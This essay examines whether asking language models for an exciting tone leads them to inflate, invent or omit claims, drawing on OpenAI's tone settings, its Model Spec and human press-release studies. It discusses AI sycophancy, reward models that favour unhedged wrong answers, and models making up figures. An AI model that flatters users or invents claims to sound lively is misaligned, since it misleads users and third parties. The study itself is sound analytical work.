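# Does asking a language model to sound exciting make it less accurate?

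## What is being asked when a model is told to sound exciting?

People often tell language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, how their writing should sound. They ask for an energetic product launch announcement, a rousing speech, or a livelier version of a dull abstract. ChatGPT users can also set such a preference once for all their chats. OpenAI explains how on its help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, where it tells users that they can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". A request for excitement might change only how an answer sounds, or it might also lead the model to overstate what it knows or make things up.

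OpenAI announced the settings for warmth and enthusiasm on 19 December 2025. Users can set each to more, less or default. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, the settings probably grew out of users' complaints earlier that year that GPT-5 sounded less friendly than GPT-4o, the model it replaced.

### Two answers about job interviews

OpenAI illustrates the settings with sample answers to the same request, for tips on preparing for a job interview. *Tone* is the attitude a text conveys, such as excited, neutral or warm. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false and that someone could check. The enthusiastic sample answer opens with "Nice", which is only tone, but the same sentence also claims that interview preparation "pays off fast".

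The calm sample doesn't mention speed. It begins with the advice that researching the company, practising answers and preparing suitable examples "generally" improve one's preparation. "Generally" is a *hedge*, a word that limits the writer's commitment to a claim, like "may" or "suggests". The claim is also smaller because it is only about better preparation, not a better result.

In the enthusiastic version, a few good stories, some smart questions and a quick look into the company "will do it", which, taken literally, means these steps are enough. The calm version contains no such assurance, and it includes advice, missing from the enthusiastic one, to practise your answers and plan the logistics of the day. Both samples are 31 words long, so the words used to convey energy left less room for advice. OpenAI's description of the less enthusiastic setting includes a promise to keep "the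 same response length and completeness", but its description of the more enthusiastic setting does not.

OpenAI wanted the two answers to show only a change of vibe, but the claims changed too. These changes wouldn't harm a job seeker, who knows how to take a phrase like "will do it". The answers are also illustrations on a help page, and we can't tell from a single pair how often a real model changes its claims in this way.

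### Puffery, inflation, invention, omission

Interview tips are a mild example, because little in either answer can be checked. Now suppose a company gives a model a short note about a sleep app. Forty volunteers used the app for a month, and by the end they were falling asleep eight minutes sooner on average. The trial had no comparison group. The company asks for an exciting paragraph based on the note.

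The model might write that the app is an amazing way to end the day. That is *puffery*, vague praise that makes no checkable claim, and most readers discount it. The model might instead write that the app makes people fall asleep sooner. That is *inflation*, a real claim made stronger than the evidence allows. Without a comparison group, nobody knows whether the app, the season, or simply taking part in a trial made the difference. A claim can be inflated in certainty ("will" in place of "may"), in causation, in size, or in scope, as when forty volunteers become "people".

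The model might go further and add that nine in ten users recommend the app, a figure that isn't in the note and that nobody collected. This would be an *invention*, a claim with no basis in the source or the facts. Or the model might get every number right but drop the remark about the comparison group. This would be an *omission*, which means leaving out a limit or caveat that changes what the reader should believe.

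A missing caveat matters only if it would have changed what the reader believed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary" caveats, among other habits that interrupt a conversation. OpenAI presented the change as an improvement in accuracy as well as in tone and flow.

Some words are hard to sort this way. "Breakthrough" is puffery when it appears next to "amazing" in an advertisement. In a paragraph about a medical trial, a reader may take it to mean that researchers had been stuck on a problem and no longer are, and a specialist could argue that this is false. "The first" also sounds promotional, but "the first app to help people fall asleep sooner" is plainly a claim, even if checking it would mean looking through every earlier app. Two careful people can classify "breakthrough" differently, and their decision will change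 any count of inflated claims.

Whether "the first" is correct also depends on the standard used. *Faithfulness* is a text's agreement with the source it was based on, and *factual accuracy* is its agreement with the world. Suppose the company's note contains nothing about rival apps, but the app really was the first of its kind. The sentence is then factually accurate but not faithful. The reverse happens when the note contains a mistake. If the true average was three minutes and someone typed eight, a model that repeats the eight is faithful but wrong. Experimenters who ask a model to rewrite a document usually test faithfulness, because they can compare the result with the original. Those who ask trivia or medical questions test factual accuracy. A finding about one may not hold for the other, since a model told to sound exciting might stick closely to a document it is given and still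 get facts wrong when it has to recall them.

### Ways to set a tone

A user can ask directly for an exciting text, and the request usually applies to a single answer or conversation. A *system prompt* can make the same request in advance. It is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, usually from the company that runs the service, and the user may never see it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a "Personality System Prompt Update" to make the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational. The enthusiasm setting is also a standing instruction, but the user chooses it. It applies to every new chat, together with a chosen personality, any custom instructions and any saved memories. One answer can therefore reflect several instructions about tone, including some the user has forgotten giving.

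These methods all leave the model itself unchanged, but training alters it. In *fine-tuning*, developers train an existing model further on chosen examples, such as a few thousand lively replies, until it writes that way by default. In *preference training*, people or a scoring model compare answers, and developers train the model to produce answers more like the ones ranked higher. If the raters happen to like upbeat answers, the model will become more upbeat even if nobody asks for excitement. If they like being told they are right, it may develop *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of the truth.

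Researchers can also make a model's output more excited without instructing or retraining it, by changing its activations as it writes. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text, and the choice of each next word depends on them. Researchers compare the activations for excited and calm passages to find a direction that separates the two, then push the activations along that direction.

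The choice of method affects what an experiment can prove. With a request or a system prompt, the experimenter can run the same model with and without the instruction. A fine-tuned model may differ from the original in more than tone, since further training on almost any narrow set of examples can make a model lose some of its knowledge. To attribute a loss of accuracy to the tone, the experimenter needs a *neutral-tone control*, a second model trained on the same data without the tone change. This is important for experiments on warmth, a tone similar to excitement.

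### The mood of the question

Everything so far has concerned the tone of the model's answer. Another line of research varies the tone of the user's message, and its results are easy to mistake for evidence about asking a model to sound exciting.

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added phrases of joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to factual questions and scored GPT-4o mini's answers in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*. GPT-4o mini is a small model that OpenAI had replaced in ChatGPT the year before. The researchers started with 17 phrases written by people and had the model generate 415 more. Accuracy hardly changed. The largest change came from the human-written phrases of encouragement, which raised the score from 91% to 93%. Joy raised it from 91% to 92.6%, and anger and insecurity barely changed it. The researchers ran no significance tests, so even the two-point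 gain may be noise.

Patel and colleagues did find that some cheerful phrases made the answers more positive. When GPT-4o mini gave feedback on mathematical solutions, model-written encouragement produced a score of 0.73, where 0.5 would mean no difference. They treat this as a sign of sycophancy. But the scores came from a *model judge*, a language model that scores the output of another. The judge, also GPT-4o mini, was asked to choose the more positive of two answers, so it could easily have been picking up cheerfulness rather than flattery. Human-written encouragement did not have the same effect, with a score of 0.48 for mathematics.

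Most importantly, nobody in this experiment asked for an exciting answer. A user's mood doesn't determine the style they want. A cheerful user may want a dry table of figures, for example. The finding that joyful questions don't affect accuracy is mildly reassuring about joyful users, but it doesn't show whether asking for an exciting answer affects accuracy.

### Persuasion on request

Much exciting text is also meant to persuade, so developers have to decide how truthful a model must be when the user wants advocacy. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, permits most persuasion on request (OpenAI, 2025). If a user asks for the case for limiting buildings to three storeys, the model should make it without refusing or lecturing the user on the other side. It should also make an honest attempt to persuade a user who writes that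 taxes are bad and adds "Change my mind."

The same edition contains a rule against lying. By default, the model should not mislead the user, the application developer or third parties, either by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Because the rule depends on intention, it is harder to apply when a model fills out a lively paragraph with a plausible number, since it is unclear what intention means in that case.

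Whether a request for excitement affects this rule depends on how OpenAI ranks instructions. Tone and style are guidelines, the lowest rank, which a user can override implicitly. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for some swearing. Truthfulness ranks higher, and only an explicit instruction can override it. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that defaults of this higher rank "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", which is slightly at odds with the help page. By this standard, a user who says "make it exciting" has implicitly asked for exclamation marks but not for false figures.

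It is harder to say whether a model may drop its hedges to sound exciting. In the 2025 edition, the advice on expressing uncertainty was only a guideline, so a request for punchy prose could in principle override it. Yet the rule against lying also required the model to clarify uncertainty "whenever needed". OpenAI also ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and ranked a confident wrong answer last, below both a hedged wrong answer and no answer. Under that ranking, dropping a hedge to sound livelier improves the answer only if it is right.

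In one of the worked examples in the 2025 edition, a user writing a satirical news article asks for fake government statistics, and the approved response supplies an unemployment rate of 2.3%. OpenAI's reason is that this isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. That reason doesn't apply to a press release for the sleep app. The company asked for excitement, and it will assume that "nine in ten users" has a source. If it publishes the figure, the figure also misleads readers, who never saw the request. Readers expect advertising to be one-sided and may discount a word like "amazing", but they don't expect a percentage to come from a survey that never took place.

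A user might openly order false statistics for a real advertisement. OpenAI's default protects third parties, but an explicit instruction can override it. In a similar example, the company relies instead on its usage policies, which a user may violate by misleading others with a model's output. That is arguably too permissive, but the dispute is about whether a model should obey an order to write something false. A request to sound exciting raises a different problem, because the model may state a falsehood that nobody asked for.

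OpenAI has since reorganised its Model Spec around five values, in an edition it introduced on 29 October 2026 in the post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in both philosophy and practice.

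OpenAI treats the Spec as partly a description of how its models behave and partly a target, and it concedes that its released models do not yet fully match it. Training can lag behind a revision or teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and no training process covers every situation in which someone might ask a model to sound more energetic.

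## What do studies of press releases and scientific hype show about human writers?

University press officers have long turned cautious research papers into short texts that journalists will want to read, much as people now ask language models to do. Because both the papers and the press releases are public, researchers can compare them and see which claims became stronger. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of an exciting tone, because a press release is usually not only livelier than a journal article but also shorter, simpler and written for different readers. Any of these differences could change a claim.

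### From paper to press release to news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared the releases with the papers they announced and with the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than anything in the paper. This kind of exaggeration is inflation, and the study tested for faithfulness to the papers without judging whether the papers themselves were right.

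The coders looked for exaggerated advice, exaggerated causal claims and unwarranted conclusions about people from animal research. They rated advice on a four-step scale that rose from no advice to hints, then recommendations to professionals, then direct advice to the public. If a paper only hinted that children keep fit by exercising with a friend, and the press release told parents to arrange it, the coders counted the release as exaggerated.

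The coders assessed causal claims only for correlational studies, in which researchers observe people without intervening. If wine drinkers have more of some disease, the wine may be causing it, the disease may be leading people to drink, or something else may be causing both. The coders rated each main claim on a seven-point scale, with "wine is associated with cancer" near the bottom, "wine might increase the risk of cancer" higher, and "wine increases the risk of cancer" at the top. For research on animals or cells, they checked whether the press release presented the finding as one about humans when the paper did not. For example, a reference to "a pregnant woman's stress" would count as a claim about humans even if no women took part in the study.

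Of the press releases that could be checked for each kind of exaggeration, 40% gave exaggerated advice, 33% exaggerated a causal claim, and 36% exaggerated what the findings implied for humans.

When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Sumner and colleagues express such gaps as odds ratios. The odds of a story exaggerating were about 81 to 19 after an exaggerated release and 18 to 82 otherwise, a ratio of roughly 20. The odds ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for animal research, though the animal research figure comes from only 48 press releases and could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 211.

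Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' press releases, which scientists usually help to draft and then approve. But this study is correlational, and some papers may lead press officers and journalists to make the same overstatement independently.

Exaggeration may not have increased news coverage much. Of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The gap was also seven points for exaggerated advice and for exaggerated claims about animal research. None of these gaps was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a gain as large as 20 points.

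### Two repeats

The same group then studied press releases issued by eight leading journals, including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, coded 534 of these releases from 2011. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, returned to the original 20 universities and coded 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

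| | Universities, 2011 | Journals, 2011 | Universities, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases with exaggerated advice | 40% | 23% | 51% |
| Press releases with exaggerated causal claims | 33% | 21% | 27% |
| Press releases with exaggerated inference to humans | 36% | 11% | 21% |
| News stories that overstate a cause, if the press release does | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| News stories that overstate a cause, if the press release doesn't | 18% | 26% | 16% |

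The results for causal claims are very stable, but those for advice are not. In the later university sample, exaggerated advice was no more common in the news after an exaggerated press release than after a faithful one. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggeration caused this. If a study links chocolate to better health, a press officer may add that nobody should eat too much of it. The coders had to count this as exaggeration because the advice wasn't in the paper, even though it makes the text more cautious. The same problem will arise with models, since a sensible warning that a model adds to a summary is unfaithful by a strict standard.

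Some of the exaggerated claims about humans probably came from discretion rather than enthusiasm. Researchers and press officers had told the team that they sometimes left out any mention of animals to avoid drawing attention to their laboratories. The exaggeration became less common after many UK institutions agreed in 2014 to be open about animal research.

Sumner and colleagues suggest that, in other cases, writers overstate findings when they cut hedges to make sentences short and direct. Typical changes were small, such as "might increase" becoming "boosts", and the team had no evidence that anyone meant to hype the research. A model's exciting summary may likewise overstate a paper simply because it is a summary, so a test also needs a plain summary of the same length for comparison.

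### A trial that changed the wording

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether careful press releases cause careful news by suggesting edits to 312 press releases from nine UK press offices shortly before publication. They randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence, with words like "may" for correlational studies and plain causal verbs for experiments. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group received both suggestions, and the control group received only an irrelevant change of wording, such as "drink" for "beverage".

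The press offices were free to refuse the suggestion, and often did. A bigger problem was that many of the drafts were already cautious. In the published press releases, 91% of main claims fitted the evidence in the groups that received the suggestion, compared with 82% in the other groups. With so little difference between the groups, the trial had little chance of detecting an effect. In the news, 56% of headlines fitted the evidence in the groups with the suggestion and 52% in the others, a small but statistically significant difference. For the stories' main claims, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

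Adams and colleagues then compared the press releases by their final wording instead of by random group, and found a large difference. Main claims in the news fitted the evidence in 67% of stories after a well-worded release, and in 39% after a badly worded one. Explicit statements about cause and effect appeared in 20% of stories if the press release contained one, and in under 1% if it didn't. This comparison reflects what journalists read, but it is no longer randomised, and offices that choose careful wording may differ in other ways. It seems very likely that journalists copy the strength of a claim from the press release, but the randomised comparison proves only a small effect on headlines.

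The trial also offers some reassurance about coverage, mainly when press releases are compared by their final wording. In the randomised comparison, 55% were covered with or without the suggestion to fit claims to evidence, but the two groups hardly differed in wording, so little difference in coverage could be expected. In the comparison by final wording, press releases whose claims fitted the evidence were not significantly less likely to be covered. Of those that explained what the study could show about cause, 66% were covered, against 52% of the rest.

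Bratton and colleagues also found no significant gain from exaggeration, but they cite a Dutch analysis of 129 press releases in which the exaggerated ones were about one and a half times as likely to reach the news. They describe an experiment in which trainee journalists judged press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither noticeably affected which stories they picked. The trainees mostly gave the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience as their reasons.

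### Spin in the papers themselves

All these studies use the journal article as the standard, but journal articles can overstate their own results. Medical researchers call this *spin*. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) defines it as reporting that emphasises, intentionally or not, the benefit of the treatment under test. Suppose a drug fails on the outcome a trial was designed to measure but seems to help one subgroup of patients. An abstract that concludes with the subgroup and leaves out the failure contains spin, even if every number in it is correct.

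Yavchitz and colleagues examined 70 trials that had press releases and found spin in 40% of the abstracts' conclusions and 47% of the press releases. Most of the spin in the press releases began in the abstract. When the abstract's conclusion contained spin, 93% of press releases did too, compared with 17% when it didn't. This is consistent with the results of Sumner and colleagues, whose study could not have detected overstatements that were already in the paper. A faithful rewrite may therefore mislead if the original contains spin, and the same problem arises when models summarise research.

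The team also asked people to judge each treatment from either the full article or the press release. Readers of the articles considered 54% of the treatments beneficial, and readers of the press releases 79%. Press releases led readers to overestimate the benefit more often when the evidence was weak. This happened in 46% of the smaller trials but only 9% of the larger ones. It also happened in 42% of trials with no significant main result and 20% of the others, although spin was about equally common in the press releases for both groups. Deciding what counts as spin takes judgement, and the two coders agreed only moderately well.

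Later reviews have found that spin is common when a trial's main result is disappointing. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 heart trials without a significant main result, and 48% of their abstracts had spin in the conclusions. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a June 2026 review of trials in a blood cancer, found spin in 25 of 71. The most common form was optimistic language about unfavourable results, such as calling a non-significant finding "encouraging", which, like "breakthrough", is a substantive claim when it describes a medical trial.

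### What spin does to readers

For a long time, few researchers tested whether spin affects readers. According to *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a 2017 review, only two of 35 reports on spin had examined this.

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014) describes a trial in which 300 clinicians each read the abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not significant. Some read the abstract as published, with spin, and the others read a version with the spin removed. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read the published version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, which suggests that some of them noticed something wrong, but the spin still increased their interest in reading the full article by 0.77 points.

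The effect was larger on patients and carers. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) gave 900 members of an online health community a real news story about a drug, with or without its spin. Participants rated how likely the drug was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who read the version with spin gave higher ratings, by 1.7 points for stories about animal or laboratory studies, 1.8 for early trials in people and 2.3 for later randomised trials.

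These differences probably overstate the effect of ordinary spin. The researchers chose stories with a lot of spin, and their versions without spin had added warnings as well as milder wording. In stories about animal studies, for example, they could add that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients. They also removed loaded language from 29 of the 30 stories. Because tone, claims and caveats changed together, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect came from tone alone.

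### Counting promotional words

Other research measures tone more directly, by counting words. In *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015) searched a large database of medical research for 25 positive words, including "novel", "robust" and "unprecedented". The proportion of abstracts containing them rose from 2.0% in the late 1970s to 17.5% in 2014. Negative words also rose, from 1.3% to 3.2%, but neutral words did not.

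Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, studied 901,717 abstracts of successful funding applications to the US National Institutes of Health. They identified 139 promotional adjectives, including "exciting", "groundbreaking" and "incredible", whose frequency changed between 1985 and 2020, and 130 of them became more common. The share of abstracts containing at least one of the words rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. The increase amounts to almost three extra adjectives in an abstract of average length.

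The counts of hype words don't show whether scientists now make more false claims. Millar and colleagues treated a word as hype if they could delete it, or replace it with a more neutral one, without changing the information in the sentence, so hype by this definition adds little or no factual content. A word could make the list even if only about a third of its uses were promotional, so the totals include many ordinary uses. Some listed words, such as "largest" and "safer", can also make true claims, and projects have grown larger. Applicants may also repeat "significance" and "innovation" because they know the funder scores them on both.

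Words also lose force through overuse, which linguists call semantic bleaching. "Novel" appeared in 36% of the 2020 abstracts, and a reader who sees it that often will probably take it to mean only "new". Even "excited" is an unreliable sign of excitement. Furuse (2026), in *Expressive Punctuation and Subjective Adjectives in Biomedical Abstracts for Scholarly Communication*, found that "excited" and "exciting" had become more common since 1990 in a collection of 23.6 million abstracts, though both remain rare. But Furuse points out that a word search can't distinguish an author's excitement from a technical use such as "excited electron".

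Writers can also exaggerate in calm language. "Wine increases the risk of cancer" contains no promotional words, yet it would be at the top of the scale that Sumner and colleagues used for causal claims. A study that counts only lively words will miss this kind of exaggeration.

### What people do when they want to persuade

The press release studies examined finished texts, so they can't show how a writer's goal affects the writing. Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2018), in *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, varied the goal. They asked 1,285 people to write a five-star review of a product such as a toaster or a film. They told some to persuade readers to buy it and others to describe its good points. They then scored the adjectives with a word list that rates how positive and how emotional each one is. For example, "wonderful" and "perfect" are about equally positive, but "wonderful" is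 far more emotional.

People who tried to persuade chose only slightly more emotional words, averaging 5.48 on a nine-point scale against 5.38 for those who didn't. Their words were no more extreme in how positive they were. About four in ten reviews contained no suitable adjectives, so the researchers had to leave them out.

A second experiment produced a clearer effect. Participants thought of a novel they would give five stars and listed adjectives for it, and some were offered a dollar for each later participant who chose their book. The offer raised the emotional score of the adjectives from 4.71 to 5.06, while the words became slightly less extreme. Memorising an eight-digit number at the same time made no difference, so the shift doesn't seem to take much deliberate thought. *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire*, from the Association for Psychological Science,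 gives "exciting" and "thrilling" as examples of the words people used, and reports that people chose emotional words even for an audience described to them as rational.

Rocklage and colleagues found that trying to persuade led people to use more emotional language. They did not test whether asking for emotional language leads people to make stronger claims, which would be closer to a request for excitement. They also did not check whether the reviews were true. Some participants had probably never used the toaster they were praising and may well have invented their experiences with it. Still, the experiments show that people can make their language more emotional without making their verdict more favourable.

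### Expectations for models

Language models learn to write largely from human text, so it is reasonable to expect them to share some human habits. If they behave like press officers, they should exaggerate real findings much more often than they invent details. A model asked for an exciting account of the sleep app trial should change "fell asleep sooner" to "makes you fall asleep sooner" more often than it makes up a survey. The human evidence for this is indirect, because none of the coding schemes had a category for made-up figures. Press officers also have a scientist who reads the draft and would notice a strange number, while a model often works without one. If new figures appear in a model's exciting texts as often as strengthened verbs, then the model is not behaving like a press officer in this respect.

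Caveats should be among the first things lost when research is rewritten to sound exciting. In the combined sample of university and journal press releases, only 14% of those about correlational research included a caveat about cause. That doesn't prove that anyone removed caveats, because the researchers didn't report how many the papers contained. The loss is clearer between press release and news story. When a press release included such a caveat, 46% of the news stories had one, whereas about 80% of stories repeated an exaggerated causal claim from a press release. An experimenter testing a language model can count the caveats in the source and compare how many remain in a plain rewrite and in an exciting one.

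Weak or heavily hedged findings should also lose more accuracy than strong ones, partly because a claim like "increases the risk" is already at the top of the causal scale. A fair test would therefore include strong findings whose size or scope a model could still exaggerate, for example by calling a well-established benefit of eight minutes "dramatic".

The last expectation is that accurate text can keep its audience. Most of the evidence concerns journalists, who seem to choose stories mainly by topic, though the Dutch result suggests otherwise. The clinicians who read abstracts with spin also wanted to read more. But their abstracts differed in their claims as well as their tone, so the clinicians may have been drawn by the false claim that the treatment worked. An experimenter could separate the effects of tone and claims by giving readers two equally lively accounts of the same finding,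 only one of which keeps the caveats, and asking which they would go on reading.

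## Why might a request for excitement change what a model claims?

Suppose the sleep app company asks for an exciting paragraph, and the model makes up the claim that nine in ten users recommend the app. A request about tone could lead to a made-up figure like this, or to an overstated result, for at least six reasons. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different mistakes in different models, so experiments can partly separate them. Few experiments so far have involved a request for excitement, and most have tested something related, such as joy, creativity or forceful wording.

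### Learned genre

The first and longest stage of training, *pretraining*, teaches a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of human text. The result is a *base model*, which developers turn into a chat model with fine-tuning and preference training.

In the pretraining text, tone and content come together. Much of the excited writing about products is advertising, and advertisements often contain satisfaction figures, testimonials and promises. A model that has learnt this pattern could produce the same kinds of claim when a user asks only for the tone. In terms of probability, the chance that a text contains a certain kind of claim, given its tone, is a sum over genres:

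P(claim | tone) = Σ P(claim | genre, tone) × P(genre | tone)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that all texts about apps are either advertisements or research reports, and that advertisements make up 80% of the excited texts but only 10% of the calm ones. Suppose also that, regardless of tone, 30% of advertisements and 2% of research reports contain a satisfaction figure.

- Excited text: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.244
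- Calm text: 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048

A satisfaction figure is about five times as likely to appear in an excited text, although within each genre tone makes no difference. The figures in the original advertisements may have been true, but when a model attaches one to an app whose users nobody surveyed, the figure is made up.

A real model also has the company's note to work from, which should make an unsupported figure much less likely than in this example. Excited words also don't always indicate advertising. Nearly all successful grant abstracts now contain promotional adjectives, so "novel" is only weak evidence of a text's genre, though "amazing" is stronger evidence.

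An experimenter can test this explanation by fixing the genre. With the numbers above, an exciting research report would have a 2% chance of containing a satisfaction figure, the same as a calm one. If exciting reports still contained more unsupported claims, genre could not be the whole cause. If the explanation is right, the type of error should also depend on the genre, with made-up satisfaction figures more common in advertising copy and made-up expert quotations more common in news stories.

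### An inferred character

To predict dialogue and stories well, a model has to predict how different people talk and behave. Building on this idea, Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A request for excitement might move the model from a careful assistant towards someone more like a salesman, and the model could then adopt a salesman's attitude to facts along with his way of talking.

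If a request for excitement makes the model write as a careless character, it should also get unrelated facts wrong, whereas if the model is imitating a genre it has learned, its errors should be limited to that genre's stock claims.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues formalize this idea in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). In their model, a persona, meaning a group of similar speakers, determines which individual speakers are likely, and each speaker determines which texts are likely. They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early chat model, with questions that invite common misconceptions. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers reduced it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't produce the gain, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain it.

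On a separate set of misconceptions, the score rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so the harm carried over more clearly than the gain.

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues showed when such a character can form. They trained small models from scratch on equations from imaginary speakers, some of whom usually used the correct meaning of each symbol and some of whom usually didn't. The team could predict from a model's activations whether its next answer would be true when the same speakers were reliable across all symbols, but this was harder when each speaker was reliable on different symbols. By the same logic, an excited tone should make a model less truthful only if excited speakers in its training text are less reliable in general. Fans and salesmen may well be less reliable, but excited speakers can also include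 teachers and scientists.

The study covers only falsehoods that circulate in the training text, not ones that a model makes up. It therefore does more to explain why an excited model would repeat a health myth than why it would invent a survey. To test the character explanation directly, one could ask a model to write the same paragraph as an excited salesman and as an excited statistician. If the statistician's paragraph were no more accurate, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

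### Preference training

If the people who compare answers in preference training tend to choose confident and pleasing ones, the model will learn to write that way, and a request for excitement may make its answers even more confident and pleasing.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) investigated where overconfidence comes from in models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families. The base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain", while the versions with preference training used more expressions of certainty than hedges. The team then examined a reward model, which learns from human choices and scores answers in place of people during training. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86.

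The human choices behind such scores showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. But expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so people were biased against hedging but did not favour emphasis. If preference training explains the sleep app's paragraph, we should expect unhedged claims such as "reduces the time it takes to fall asleep" more often than emphatic ones such as "definitely reduces".

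Later reward models have similar faults. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were stated with uncertainty. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models favoured vague answers and jargon more than people did. A preference for vagueness, though, would encourage puffery without specifics rather than made-up percentages. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites research in which answers that matched the user's stated view often earned higher ratings.

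Preference training can also make a model hedge more, depending on which answers the judge rates higher. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model for images and text, before and after training on a model judge's preferences. On one test, the model's uses of "appears to" or a close variant rose from 649 to 1,252, and its uses of "seems to" rose from 82 to 315.

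If training penalises hedges, it should make a model overconfident in every tone, so the penalty alone doesn't explain a difference between excited and calm text. The people or scoring models that rated the answers would also need to have been more lenient about facts when the text was lively, perhaps because they judged a slogan by its energy. None of these results tests whether they were. A developer who rewarded a model for sales or clicks would create more direct pressure to overstate claims.

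The natural way to test whether preference training causes the effect is to compare a chat model with its base model. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the experimenter would have to give them an excited or calm opening to continue. If the tone changed the base model's claims as much as the chat model's, preference training could not be the cause.

### Too little to be excited about

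An average improvement of eight minutes is not very exciting. If the company asks for one lively sentence, a model can use puffery. But the note doesn't contain five thrilling reasons to download the app, so if the company asks for five, the model has to repeat itself, state that there are too few, or add something that isn't in the note. On this explanation, the errors come from the task, and a human copywriter with the same note would be tempted to make them too.

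The closest experiments use pictures. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which researchers ask a model about something that isn't in the image, using five versions of the prompt that range from cautious to very forceful. The model can't both follow the most forceful prompts and describe the picture accurately.

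*Tone Matters* (2026) reports results for a similar series. A model judge rated how confident and specific the invented content was, on a scale from 1 to 5. For every model, this score rose markedly between the first and second levels, as answers went from cautious to assertive. In these models, the frequency of inventions did not keep rising with pressure, and in some cases stronger pressure reduced both the frequency and the confidence. Very forceful wording may make the conflict easier to detect. But the study varied how insistent the question was, and a cheerful request for five reasons may not have the same effect.

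This explanation depends on how dull a finding is, regardless of how strong the evidence is. A benefit of eight minutes would be dull even if ten large trials had confirmed it, while a cure would be exciting even if the evidence came from only two patients. An experimenter could test the explanation by giving a model some notes with dull findings and others with exciting ones. If it is right, the model should often add claims to the dull notes and rarely to the exciting ones, however good the evidence. If the model invented just as much from the exciting notes, a shortage of exciting material couldn't be the reason.

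### Losing the hedges

Cautious wording often sounds flat. For example, "may help some people fall asleep slightly sooner" is accurate, but a writer who wants energy will first cut "may", "some" and "slightly". Deleting those words makes the claim stronger, even if the writer adds nothing. In OpenAI's sample answers about job interviews, "generally" appeared only in the calm version.

A model can mislead readers by dropping a hedge such as "I think", even if it adds no expression of certainty. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the first words of a model's answer. People chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it was a plain statement. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

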